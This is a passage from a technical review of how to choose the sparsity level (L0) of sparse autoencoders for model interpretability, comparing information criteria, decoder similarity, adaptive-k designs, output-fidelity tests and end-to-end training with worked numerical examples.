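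Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) show in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that a similar conflict is general when L0 measures the length of the message. In their simplified model, the concepts are at right angles and have equal strength. If every latent represents a single concept, L0 and the squared error always add up to the average number of active concepts, so each unit of L0 removes one unit of error. An SAE that mixes concepts can achieve a lower total when the concepts often occur together. In the first version of the f₁ and f₂ example, an average of 1.2 features are active, so separate latents need an L0 of 1.2 to reach zero error, while the mixed dictionary needs only 0.8. A short message therefore doesn't guarantee that each latent represents a single feature.

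### Charging for the residual

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only SAEs that meet the same error limit, so their method can't be used to choose that limit. Allowing more error usually gives a sparser SAE. The natural fix is to have the sender transmit the residual too, as Ramírez and Sapiro do for images. SAEs with different errors can then be compared, because a larger residual takes more bits to send.

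But the sender has to decide how precisely to transmit the activation, and that choice determines L0. The activation vector from the first section, for example, has four directions at right angles, with strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. If each active latent takes 21.6 bits to send, as in the GPT-2 example, the formula λ = 2σ² c ln 2 gives a penalty of about 30σ², where σ² is the error variance the receiver can tolerate per coordinate. With an error variance of 0.1, λ is about 3 and two latents are worth sending. At 0.02, three are worth sending, and at 0.005, all four are.

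This is still progress if something outside the SAE can set the precision. Fel and colleagues use the error that DINOv3's tasks can tolerate. Their SAE variants activate blocks of several directions at once, so that one block can represent a curved concept. For an activation vector x, they add up four costs:

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which k of the G blocks are active. The other terms are the bits for the latent values z, the residual r, and the dictionary D, with the dictionary's bits divided among N tokens. Coding a quantity with variance v to within an acceptable error δ takes ½ log₂(v/δ) bits, or none if v is below δ, so details smaller than the tasks need add no bits.

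Fel and colleagues trained 288 models, varying the design, the number of blocks, the number active and the size of each block. Reconstruction improved with every increase in number or size, so it couldn't be used to rank the models. With a 20% error allowed, the message was usually shortest with blocks of two to four directions. Part of the saving comes from having fewer active units to identify. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 three-direction blocks are active takes about 164 bits, while specifying which 48 of 24,576 separate latents are active takes about 497, though both activate 48 directions. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust the general advantage of blocks more than any exact size. They used description length to choose the block size, not the number of active blocks, but the same calculation could be used to rank values of k.

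For the GPT-2 SAEs, description length would favor low values of k. Raising k from 32 to 48 cuts the unexplained variance from 0.138 to 0.118. If the residual is spread evenly over the 768 coordinates, this saves at most 87 bits in encoding it, whatever the precision. Identifying the 16 extra active latents takes 139 bits, not counting the bits for their values. The real difference may be smaller, because some latents fire often and take fewer bits to identify, and the residual isn't spread evenly. Even so, the result favors sparser SAEs, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most public SAEs are already too sparse.

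### Bayesian penalties and later uses

A Bayesian analysis also produces a charge for each active latent. Fel and colleagues assume that each block is active with probability π, that its values are then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V, and that the noise has variance σ². For a loss with half the squared error, the most probable code has a penalty per active block of

λ = σ² ln(V(1 − π)/π)

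Rarely active blocks get a larger penalty, which makes sense because an unlikely explanation needs more support from the data. But the penalty is again proportional to σ², and V depends on the units of the activations, so changing the units can change which blocks are active. A full Bayesian comparison would avoid this dependence on units by averaging over a block's possible values instead of using the most probable ones. BIC approximates this average, which is called the evidence. Variational SAEs build a related calculation into training, so that the SAE learns its own sparsity.

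In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), Zhao, Tang and colleagues derive a Bayesian formula for the L1 penalty. On small patches of photographs, it predicted a best penalty of 1.31, close to the 1.33 found by grid search. However, the derivation assumes that rescaling the data sets the noise variance to one, when rescaling fixes the variance of the data, not of the noise. The formula therefore leaves out the noise variance, which is the hardest quantity to determine for an SAE. Their loss also penalizes each direction that any sample uses. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets this term as a penalty for adding the direction to the dictionary. Such a term could help choose an SAE's width.

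Published attempts to choose the L0 of a language-model SAE with BIC, description length or Bayesian evidence are hard to find, but a researcher could try it without running a new sweep. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. Scoring SAEs like these requires only their latent values and residuals. Repeating the scoring at several precisions, using the residual's actual correlations, would show whether any L0 scores best over a wide range of precisions or whether the best L0 depends on the precision chosen.

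## Can the dictionary or the training process set its own sparsity?

To use BIC or description length, the trainer has to supply a noise level. Two other approaches use the SAE itself to find the right L0. Researchers can measure how similar the dictionary's directions are, since mixing features makes them more alike, or they can design SAEs that set the number of active latents for each input. The similarity measure is good at detecting when L0 is too low. Most of the self-adjusting SAEs still have a setting that controls sparsity and that the trainer has to choose.

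### Decoder similarity

When L0 is too low, many latents pick up some of the same common features, so their directions move closer together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with decoder similarity, or c_dec, which is the mean absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} |cos(w_i, w_j)|

Here w_i is the decoder direction of latent i and m is the width. Computing it requires only the decoder matrix.

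To see why mixing raises it, suppose all the features are at right angles, and each latent consists of its own feature f_i and an amount γ_i of a shared feature g, scaled to length one:

w_i = √(1 − γ_i²) f_i + γ_i g

Two latents then have only g in common, and their cosine similarity is γ_i γ_j. If every latent contains 0.3 of g, every pair has a similarity of 0.09, compared with zero in the correct dictionary. Negative mixing raises c_dec just as much, because the formula uses absolute values.

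This catches a mistake that agreement between training runs misses. The stable but wrong pair from the earlier example, f₁ and f₁ + f₂, has a similarity of 0.71, while the correct pair would have a similarity of zero.

In the 50-feature synthetic data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for BatchTopK SAEs trained from five random starts, and JumpReLU SAEs followed broadly the same pattern. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to 7.6, the correct L0 for a dictionary of that width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features in 40 dimensions, so that even the correct directions overlapped, the minimum was still roughly at the true L0.

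### Sweeps on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. At each L0, they compared c_dec with sparse probing results on more than 100 tasks.

The Llama curve has a clear minimum, like the synthetic one. On Gemma, c_dec also rises sharply at low L0, but above that it is almost flat over a long range, which includes its minimum. Both curves have an elbow at an L0 of about 200, just above the values where c_dec rises sharply. Sparse probing performance peaks at about the same L0 in both models.

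This agreement is the best evidence for c_dec, because the probing scores depend on human labels and c_dec doesn't. But on Gemma's layer 5, the elbow matches the probing results and the minimum is at a higher L0, so a program that minimized c_dec would choose that higher L0. Trainers have to judge the elbow by eye, as they already do with reconstruction plots, though here labelled tasks support the result.

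A further sweep on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a billion training tokens per SAE, compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU. c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At low L0, both had high c_dec and poor probing scores. At high L0, c_dec rose much less for JumpReLU, and its probing scores fell much less. When the right L0 is uncertain, aiming high is therefore less risky with JumpReLU than with BatchTopK.

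The difference may come from JumpReLU having a separate threshold for each latent. These thresholds are learned together with the other weights, and they vary more as L0 rises. BatchTopK has a single threshold, which receives no gradient of its own during training.

The activation projections described earlier also support this. They spread widely around zero at L0s of 10 and 2,000, which suggests that latents mix features at both extremes. The separate group of very strong projections at an L0 of 750 may mean that a single threshold makes some latents fire too often and others too rarely. This evidence is indirect, since a latent for a strong, common feature would also have large projections. If this interpretation is right, c_dec can't show the problem, because it averages over the whole dictionary and the purer latents partly offset the more mixed ones.

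### How far to trust it

The proof behind c_dec covers less than the experiments. It shows that a dictionary with a shared component scores higher than one without when all the features are at right angles to each other, but not that c_dec is lowest at the true L0. Gemma 2 2B's activation space has room for at most 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, and the SAEs had 32,768 latents, so many of their directions have to overlap.

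That overlap makes weak mixing hard to detect. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If every latent contained 0.1 of one shared feature, c_dec would rise by only about a tenth. If only a tenth of the latents contained 0.3 of it, the mixing would affect 1% of the pairs and raise c_dec by about 4%. A large rise therefore indicates strong mixing across much of the dictionary. In the synthetic data, too low an L0 causes such mixing in every latent. Too high an L0 leaves many latents correct, which may help explain why the curves are flatter when L0 is too high.

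A low c_dec doesn't guarantee correct directions, either. Latents along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ are at right angles, so their similarity is zero, but each is a mixture of f₁ and f₂. Sparse training is unlikely to produce this pair, because reconstructing f₁ alone would take both latents.

Some real concepts also need similar directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models a feature that fills several dimensions and has several latents of its own, all within the feature's subspace. For example, twenty latents spaced evenly around a circle have an average absolute similarity of 0.61, though none of them mixes in another feature. But even if the whole dictionary consisted of such groups, only 0.06% of all pairs would be within a group, and c_dec would be only about 2% higher than for random directions. That increase could still move the minimum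 of a nearly flat curve, such as the one for Gemma's layer 5.

By the same arithmetic, a dictionary's directions can be far enough apart to give a low c_dec even if parts of the dictionary are crowded. This matters for stability because Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts are the most likely to reappear in other runs. Their measure uses each latent's ten nearest neighbors, while c_dec uses all 32,767 other latents, so a latent can have ten close neighbors and be nearly at right angles to everything else. Their finding would conflict with a low c_dec only if feature mixing turned out to cause the crowding.

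Finally, c_dec depends only on the decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a latent that almost never activates, because TopK usually selects other latents. Such a latent improves the dictionary's geometry but is useless for explaining what the model does. Latents that never fire also count towards c_dec. If their directions are close to random, they pull the average towards the value for random directions, so it would be sensible to remove them before computing c_dec.

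Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these limits. They recommend c_dec for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, and advise using it alongside sparse probing where labels exist. They see the strongest case for it in SAEs for biology or chemistry models, which may have no labelled benchmark. That seems the right use, though it still requires a full sweep, because one value of c_dec is hard to interpret without the values at other L0s.

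### Adjusting L0 during training

To avoid the sweep, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to minimize c_dec within a single run. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Change L0 by a small amount δ and train for 100 steps.
2. Average c_dec over the last 10 of those steps, to reduce noise.
3. Divide the change in c_dec since the previous check by δ, which estimates the slope of c_dec against L0.
4. Pass the slope to Adam, a standard optimizer, which picks the next change in L0.

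As in the dense-to-sparse runs described earlier, L0 has to start too high and come down slowly. But c_dec is nearly flat above the right L0, so the optimizer has little slope to follow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore introduce a bias meant to keep L0 falling there. The printed formula subtracts a tenth of the slope's absolute value from the slope, which is the wrong sign for an optimizer that minimizes c_dec. A slope of 0.02 becomes 0.018, which slows L0's fall, and a slope of −0.02 becomes −0.022, which speeds up its rise. Adding that amount instead would have the intended effect, and their code may do so.

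The procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The decoder takes many steps to respond to a new L0, so each slope estimate partly reflects earlier changes, and L0 can overshoot or swing back and forth. The result depended heavily on the starting L0, the size of the bias, the learning rate, and the smallest and largest changes allowed, so the procedure saves little tuning overall. On a layer like Gemma's layer 5, even a well-tuned run might stop anywhere in the flat range, far from the elbow that matched the probing results.

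### Matching the length of the activation vector

Other methods choose the number of active latents separately for each input. BatchTopK already lets this number vary, but the user still has to choose the average. A per-input method means the user doesn't have to choose the sparsity only if it also determines that average.

The most direct attempt is in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025). If the decoder directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, then by Pythagoras' theorem the code z has the same length as the activation vector x. The paper's top-AFA SAE (for "approximate feature activation") activates as many latents as it takes for the two lengths to match.

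In the earlier example with strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, the activation vector has a squared length of 14.25. The strongest latent supplies 9 of this, the strongest two supply 13, the strongest three supply 14, and all four supply 14.25, so the rule keeps four. When the directions are at right angles and the latent values are accurate, matching the length means reconstructing the vector perfectly. Any noise in the vector adds to its length, and the SAE would have to activate more latents to match it.

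For directions that overlap slightly, Lee and colleagues prove that

‖x‖²/(1 + ε(m − 1)) ≤ ‖z‖² ≤ ‖x‖²/(1 − ε(m − 1))

where ε is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. The upper limit exists only if ε is below 1/(m − 1), or about 0.00006 for 16,384 latents. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of 0.02, so the guarantee is empty for an SAE of realistic size. The approximation itself may still be good, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. For equally strong latents with random directions, the typical error in the squared length would be only about 3%. It would be larger if latents that fire together tend to point in similar directions.

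Lee and colleagues report that top-AFA SAEs reconstruct about as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs without anyone tuning k. Training does add a weighted loss term that pushes the two lengths to match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the weight may affect L0, and that these SAEs seem to end up with a much higher L0 than people usually consider practical. We would expect a high L0 from a rule that treats the whole activation vector as features. Good reconstruction at such a high L0 is weak evidence that the rule sets L0 well.

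### Predicting how many latents an input needs

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, base the number on how complex the text is. They had the language model GPT-4.1-mini rate 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, then learned to predict the rating c from the activation of each passage's last token. On Gemma 2 2B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings. A fixed formula turns the prediction into a number of latents:

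k = k_min + (k_max − k_min)/(1 + e^(−6(c/10 − 0.5)))

With k_min at 20 and k_max at 320, a passage with a predicted rating of 3.18 gets 95 latents and one with 9.19 gets 298.

In tests by Yao and colleagues, the average k still depended on the limits they set, although they say that the method removes the need for extensive tuning. On Gemma 2 2B, raising k_max from 320 to 640 raised the average k from 214 to 415. Explained variance rose from 0.743 to 0.789, as it would in an ordinary TopK sweep. Replacing the formula with an exponential one lowered the average k from 214 to 144 but explained variance only from 0.80 to 0.78. Yao and colleagues take such small differences as a sign that the method is robust. For someone choosing L0, better reconstruction is therefore little reason to prefer 214 to 144.

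The rating also describes a passage, while L0 is measured per token, so a comma that ends a difficult legal argument has the argument's rating as its training target. Even perfect ratings would not determine whether a rating of 5 should correspond to 50 latents or 500.

Yao and colleagues' design reconstructed activations better than seven others at equal sparsity, on language models from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They trained every SAE in these comparisons on 250,000 activations, or about 15 per latent, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 2,000 times as many activations. The advantage may therefore partly reflect how well each design performs when trained on very little data.

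*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) learns how many latents to use for each input, without any ratings. A small network takes the activation vector and outputs k̂, a number between zero and k_max. Ordinary TopK selection would block the gradient because it either keeps or drops each latent, so SoftSAE multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂. Gradient descent can then raise k̂ for inputs where more latents reduce the error. Near the end of training, the method freezes the small network and switches to ordinary TopK, because the SAE could otherwise encode information in latents with tiny weights.

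Without a cost, k̂ would rise towards its maximum everywhere. The loss therefore includes

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(β(average k̂ − k)))

where k is a target that the trainer chooses. With β at 5, the term is close to zero when the average is well below the target, and it grows by about 1 for each latent above it. In effect it is a sparsity penalty with a free allowance of k latents. Stępień and colleagues also set k_max to twice the target. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, the measured L0 followed the target closely:

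| Target k | Measured L0 | Explained variance | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 | 0.821 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 36.7 | 0.846 | 0.226 |
| 80 | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 |
| 160 | 152.7 | 0.891 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.029 |

Feature absorption is a fault in which specific latents fire in place of a general one. It was lowest at the highest target L0, where two tests of how cleanly the latents separate concepts also gave their best scores. This fits the view that common L0s are too low, but the person training the SAE learns it by sweeping over targets, which SoftSAE was supposed to make less important.

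SoftSAE seems to distribute latents sensibly. With CLIP, a model that represents images, it gave few latents to a single bird against a plain background and many to crowded scenes or images containing text. When Stępień and colleagues covered parts of a complex image with black rectangles, k̂ fell, but it fell more when they blurred the same content or filled it in smoothly, apparently because the rectangles' sharp edges counted as content. SoftSAE took about 6 hours to train on Gemma, compared with 2.5 for the standard designs, and its settings came from an extensive search.

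### Learning the noise level

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VAEase, which has no sparsity target or sparsity weight. It adapts the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation s for each latent and draws the latent's value from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. A useful latent has an s near zero, so its value is precise. An unused latent has a mean of zero and an s of 1, so its value is pure noise. VAEase multiplies each value by 1 − s before decoding, which leaves useful latents almost unchanged and sets unused ones to zero. This lets different inputs use different latents, whereas the decoder in an ordinary variational autoencoder has to ignore a noisy latent on every input, so nearly the same latents stay in use for all inputs.

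The loss charges each latent for differing from pure noise:

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

An unused latent costs nothing, and one with a mean of 1 and an s of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The other part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error divided by twice a noise variance v, plus (d/2) ln v for the d coordinates. Training learns v along with the weights, and the best v is the average squared error per coordinate. Substituting that value gives, up to a constant,

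(d/2) ln v + Σ_j ½(μ_j² + s_j² − 1 − ln s_j²)

This is half of an information criterion like BIC, with each coordinate counted as an observation. In the example, the full penalty for an active latent is 4.6, between AIC's 2 and BIC's 6.2 for 512 coordinates. VAEase therefore sets L0 during training, but it also treats the SAE's reconstruction error as independent noise, the assumption that made BIC unreliable for activations.

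Lu and colleagues prove that, when the data lie exactly on several smooth surfaces, the number of latents active on each input in the best solution equals the dimension of the surface it lies on. The proof requires the dictionary to have at least as many latents as the dimensions of all the surfaces added together. Under superposition, that total can be much larger than the number of features. If 50 features occur two at a time with varying strengths, the activations lie on 1,225 planes, one for each pair. The proof would then require 2,450 latents, although a correct dictionary needs only 50.

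In experiments with a few separate surfaces, the method used about as many latents as each surface had dimensions. On three four-dimensional subspaces it used 5, 4 and 4 latents, while an L1 SAE used 10, 11 and 8. On 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia language model, it used 22.5 latents on average and had a reconstruction error of 39.5, while a TopK SAE with 30 active latents had an error of 45.1. These counts depend on the cutoff between active and inactive latents, which Lu and colleagues place where it best separates the two groups. They did not examine what the latents represent. As with description length, combining features that often occur together could lower the loss, so a low count might mean that the SAE has mixed features.

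### Has the choice gone away?

A method that finds L0 itself should reach about the same value from different settings. AdaptiveK and SoftSAE fail this test, because doubling AdaptiveK's upper limit nearly doubles its average L0, and SoftSAE's L0 follows its target from 18 to 302. Both still require the user to choose a number in place of k, though they may be useful for dividing a chosen average between simple and complex inputs. JumpReLU's plateau on the 50-feature data passes the test, but only for synthetic activations. Testing top-AFA this way would mean varying the weight on its length-matching loss.

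VAEase comes closest to removing the choice, because its loss has no parameter for the desired sparsity. It still relies on an assumption about noise that may be wrong for language models, and users can't correct that assumption by adjusting a parameter. Training VAEase on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at several widths would be a good test. If its L0 were near 200 to 300, where sparse probing peaks, and its latents did as well on the same labelled tasks, the assumption would matter much less.

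## Does faithfulness to the model's output favour one sparsity level?

The substitution test replaces the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much the model's predictions change. This shows whether the SAE keeps the information that the model goes on to use. Information criteria, decoder similarity and self-adjusting SAEs do not show this, because they rely only on the activations or on the SAE's own weights. In published results, the predictions get closer to the originals as L0 rises, so the test can rule out an SAE that is too sparse but sets no upper limit on L0.

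### How the test works

The test compares two runs of the language model on the same text:

1. Run the model as usual and record the probability it gives to every possible next token.
2. Run it again as far as the SAE's layer, and replace the activation vectors there with the SAE's reconstructions.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and record the new probabilities.
4. Measure how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.

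Researchers use two measures for the last step. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They report how much it rises. KL divergence compares the full sets of probabilities, whichever token came next:

KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the original probability of token i and q_i is the new one. The result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

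KL divergence and cross-entropy can disagree. Suppose the model originally gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reconstruction changes this to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.02. If the first token comes next, cross-entropy falls by 0.18, as if the SAE had improved the model. On real text, substituting reconstructions from the SAE in *ScopeSAE* (2026) lowers cross-entropy, but with k at 64 its KL divergence is more than four times that of a TopK SAE. The paper attributes this to the SAE dropping parts of the activation that don't help to predict the next token. An SAE is supposed to explain the model as it is, including its mistakes, so KL divergence is the better measure of faithfulness.

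### Why 97% can be a poor score

A rise of 0.2 in cross-entropy is hard to judge by itself, so many papers convert it to a percentage:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − SAE loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The ablated loss is the model's cross-entropy when zeros replace the activation vectors. If the ablated loss is 10.0, the SAE loss 3.2 and the original loss 3.0, the SAE recovers 6.8/7.0, or 97%, of the loss that ablation adds. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this formula, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) rescales KL divergence the same way.

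The percentage is high mainly because the baseline predicts very poorly. It removes the whole activation vector between layers, which carries nearly everything the model has computed so far. The remaining 0.2 increase in loss means the model gives the correct token about 18% less probability on a typical prediction, which may be a large loss of capability. The percentage also depends on the baseline. If the ablated loss were 5.0 instead of 10.0, the same SAE would recover only 90%.

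*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes a more meaningful scale, the compute needed to train an ordinary language model to the same loss. Its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual formula. But with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. In the example above, if ten times the training compute lowered the model's loss by 0.2, an SAE that recovered 97% would also undo the benefit of 90% of the compute.

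These figures describe one SAE and one model that is now old, and the conversion requires losses for smaller models of the same family. Converting loss to compute makes it easier to decide how much loss is acceptable, but it can't change which L0 scores best, because a lower loss always corresponds to more compute.

### Errors in some directions matter more

Explained variance counts all errors of the same size equally, but such errors can affect the model's output differently. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 10 along the first and 1 along the second, and the later layers use only the second. An SAE that keeps only the first direction explains 91% of the variance but loses all the information the later layers use. The output would be unchanged if the SAE kept only the second direction, even though it would explain just 9% of the variance.

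Real models can come close to the first case. In many of them, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that TopK SAEs with 64 active latents explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. If 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction that the SAE reconstructs perfectly, missing a third of the rest leaves 0.03% of the total unexplained. A plot of explained variance against L0 would look flat for such a model, and someone training an SAE might conclude that very few latents are enough.

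The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same k, this reduced the rise in cross-entropy by up to 44%. L0 doesn't count the extra number that each token now needs, but one number is a small addition to 64 latents.

Sparser SAEs may also make errors that are more harmful for their size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) rescaled SAE reconstruction errors to a range of lengths and measured how much each one changed GPT-2's output. Among SAEs trained in the usual way, errors from SAEs with a lower L0 changed the output more at the same length. Explained variance depends only on the length of the errors, so it understates the damage.

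The relationship between squared error and cross-entropy also depends on the SAE's design. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that, on GPT-2 and GPT-4, TopK SAEs raised cross-entropy less than ReLU SAEs with the same L0 and squared error. When only the width varied, squared error was a good guide to the rise in cross-entropy. Explained variance is therefore a reasonable substitute for cross-entropy when comparing widths within one design, but a riskier one when comparing designs or sparsity levels.

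### Does any curve peak?

Researchers usually present output fidelity as a plot, but Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also give some of the numbers. These are for ordinary L1 SAEs at three layers of GPT-2 Small:

| Layer | L0 | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 73.5 | 0.016 |
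| 6 | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| 6 | 69.4 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 74.9 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 162.7 | 0.122 |

More latents helped at every layer, as He and colleagues also found on Qwen3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the trade-off as typical of any training method with a fixed dictionary size.

No intermediate L0 can be the best overall, because KL divergence can't fall below zero, and an SAE with enough active latents can reach zero by copying the activation vector exactly. KL divergence might still rise slightly with L0 over part of the curve, because an SAE trained on squared error could use an extra latent in a way that hurts the output. Cross-entropy could in principle be lowest at an intermediate L0, as *ScopeSAE*'s results suggest, but the model would then be predicting better with the SAE than without it, which is not faithful to its original output.

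A perfect score is also possible at the other extreme. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could have a latent for every possible activation vector. Like the SAE that copies every coordinate, it would pass the substitution test without explaining anything.

Some people look for a bend in the curve of loss against L0 instead of a peak. Braun and colleagues report that loss starts to rise dramatically as L0 falls below about 50. But between their two layer 6 SAEs, loss is almost inversely proportional to L0. On a curve like that, halving L0 doubles the loss from any starting point, and where the bend appears depends on how the axes are scaled.

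A real flattening would be more useful, because it would show the trainer where to stop adding active latents. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that very small errors hardly changed the output, and that the effect grew more steadily once the errors passed a certain length. If an SAE's errors were all below that length, more active latents would make almost no difference to the output. The table shows no such flattening, but its numbers end at an L0 of 163.

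Without a peak or a clear flattening, the trainer has to set a tolerance and take the sparsest SAE that meets it. The resulting L0 can vary a lot between layers. With a tolerance of 0.15, an L0 of 69 is enough at layer 6, while 18 is more than enough at layer 2 and 75 is too low at layer 10. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides several sparsity levels for users to choose from. For Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, it offers SAEs with L0 targets of 10 and 100 at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 at four layers of each model. The same target will probably preserve the output better at some layers than at others.

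A limit on how much the model's output may change could also set the precision that the description-length method needs. Fel and colleagues used task performance to set it for a vision model. For a language model, a trainer could use the largest error that keeps KL divergence within a chosen limit, though that error would differ between directions.

### Training on the output lowers the L0 needed

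An SAE can be trained directly to preserve the model's output, which Braun and colleagues call end-to-end training. They keep the language model's weights fixed, insert the SAE, and minimize the KL divergence between the original and new predictions plus an L1 penalty. This loss doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct the activation vector.

An SAE trained this way could reach the right predictions by a different route, using later layers in ways that the model normally doesn't. To discourage this, a second version also penalizes differences between the original and new activations at all later layers. These are the SAEs with the most similar losses at each layer:

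| Layer | Standard training | End-to-end | End-to-end, matching later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 73.5, loss +0.016 | L0 33.4, loss +0.020 | L0 36.2, loss +0.015 |
| 6 | L0 69.4, loss +0.144 | L0 27.5, loss +0.145 | L0 36.8, loss +0.124 |
| 10 | L0 162.7, loss +0.122 | L0 62.3, loss +0.131 | L0 70.2, loss +0.144 |

End-to-end SAEs need at most half as many active latents as standard ones for roughly the same loss. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but training the standard SAEs on twice as many samples, or making them wider, didn't noticeably close the gap.

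The version trained only on the output did reproduce it by a different route. It left later-layer activations much further from the originals than a standard SAE did, and runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. The version also trained to match later layers avoided both problems and still needed only about half the L0 of a standard SAE. This suggests that a standard SAE uses many of its active latents to represent parts of the activation that matter little for the model's predictions.

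The L0 needed for a given fidelity therefore depends on the goal as well as the model. Explaining the model's predictions may take half as many active latents as describing everything it represents. An end-to-end SAE with a low L0 could still mix correlated features, because a mixture can preserve the output just as it can reduce squared error. Braun and colleagues found that, for each type of training, the dictionaries with fewer live latents had directions closer to their nearest neighbours. Those dictionaries generally came from stronger penalties, so the result fits the idea that too low an L0 causes mixing, but doesn't establish it.

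Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gets most of the benefit at much lower cost. He trains the SAE on squared error as usual, then uses the output as well for only the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

For each batch, α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so the two terms count equally and their combined size matches the original loss. A sparsity penalty that suited the first stage should therefore suit the second. In practice, L0 drifted somewhat in ReLU SAEs, so Karvonen adjusted the penalty by 0.1% at each step, lowering it when L0 was below its target and raising it otherwise.

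The short second stage reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 20 to 50%. If that rise is inversely proportional to L0, as it nearly was at layer 6 of GPT-2, this has about the same effect as increasing the number of active latents by 25 to 100%. A very small correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the reduction. So part of the loss in an ordinary substitution test comes from an error that is easy to fix, and raising L0 is the wrong way to fix it.

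Karvonen also compared full end-to-end training with the short stage at k = 20, 40, 80 and 160 on Gemma 2 2B. The short stage did at least as well except at k = 20, where it hadn't finished converging. At k = 160, training on squared error alone matched full end-to-end training, so the advantage of full end-to-end training seems to shrink as L0 rises.

Better output fidelity didn't reliably produce better latents. After the short stage, ReLU SAEs improved at sparse probing but got worse at removing spurious correlations, and TopK SAEs showed smaller, inconsistent changes. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several such tests, even though their cross-entropy was similar. Karvonen suggests that the tests may favour tidy concepts over the ones the model actually uses, which would be hard to rule out. McDougall and colleagues use a similar second stage for only a few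 of their SAEs.

### The same output from different latents

Two SAEs can preserve the model's output equally well and still have very different dictionaries. The clearest evidence is *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), which compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. It covers four SAE designs on three language models and keeps the number of training steps the same.

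On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered only slightly less of the model's loss than the reference, and those trained on 25 million were generally very close to it. But for BatchTopK SAEs, only 2% of latents strictly matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Someone relying only on the substitution test could have stopped training while the dictionary was still changing substantially.

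The contrast may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, loss recovered is measured against the zero baseline, which makes scores look high, so small differences in the percentage can hide real differences in capability. In the earlier example, one percentage point corresponds to 0.07 in cross-entropy. Second, SAEs from different random starts disagree even with plenty of data, so a second SAE trained on all 500 million tokens would not match the reference perfectly either. The 29% should be compared with the match that second SAE would achieve, rather than with 100%.

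The study also proves that SAEs trained on a random part of the data and on all of it will converge to the same latents under four conditions:

- both runs use the same training objective
- the average loss on each sample approaches the true average as the data grow
- training finds the best solution
- all the best solutions have the same latents, apart from their order.

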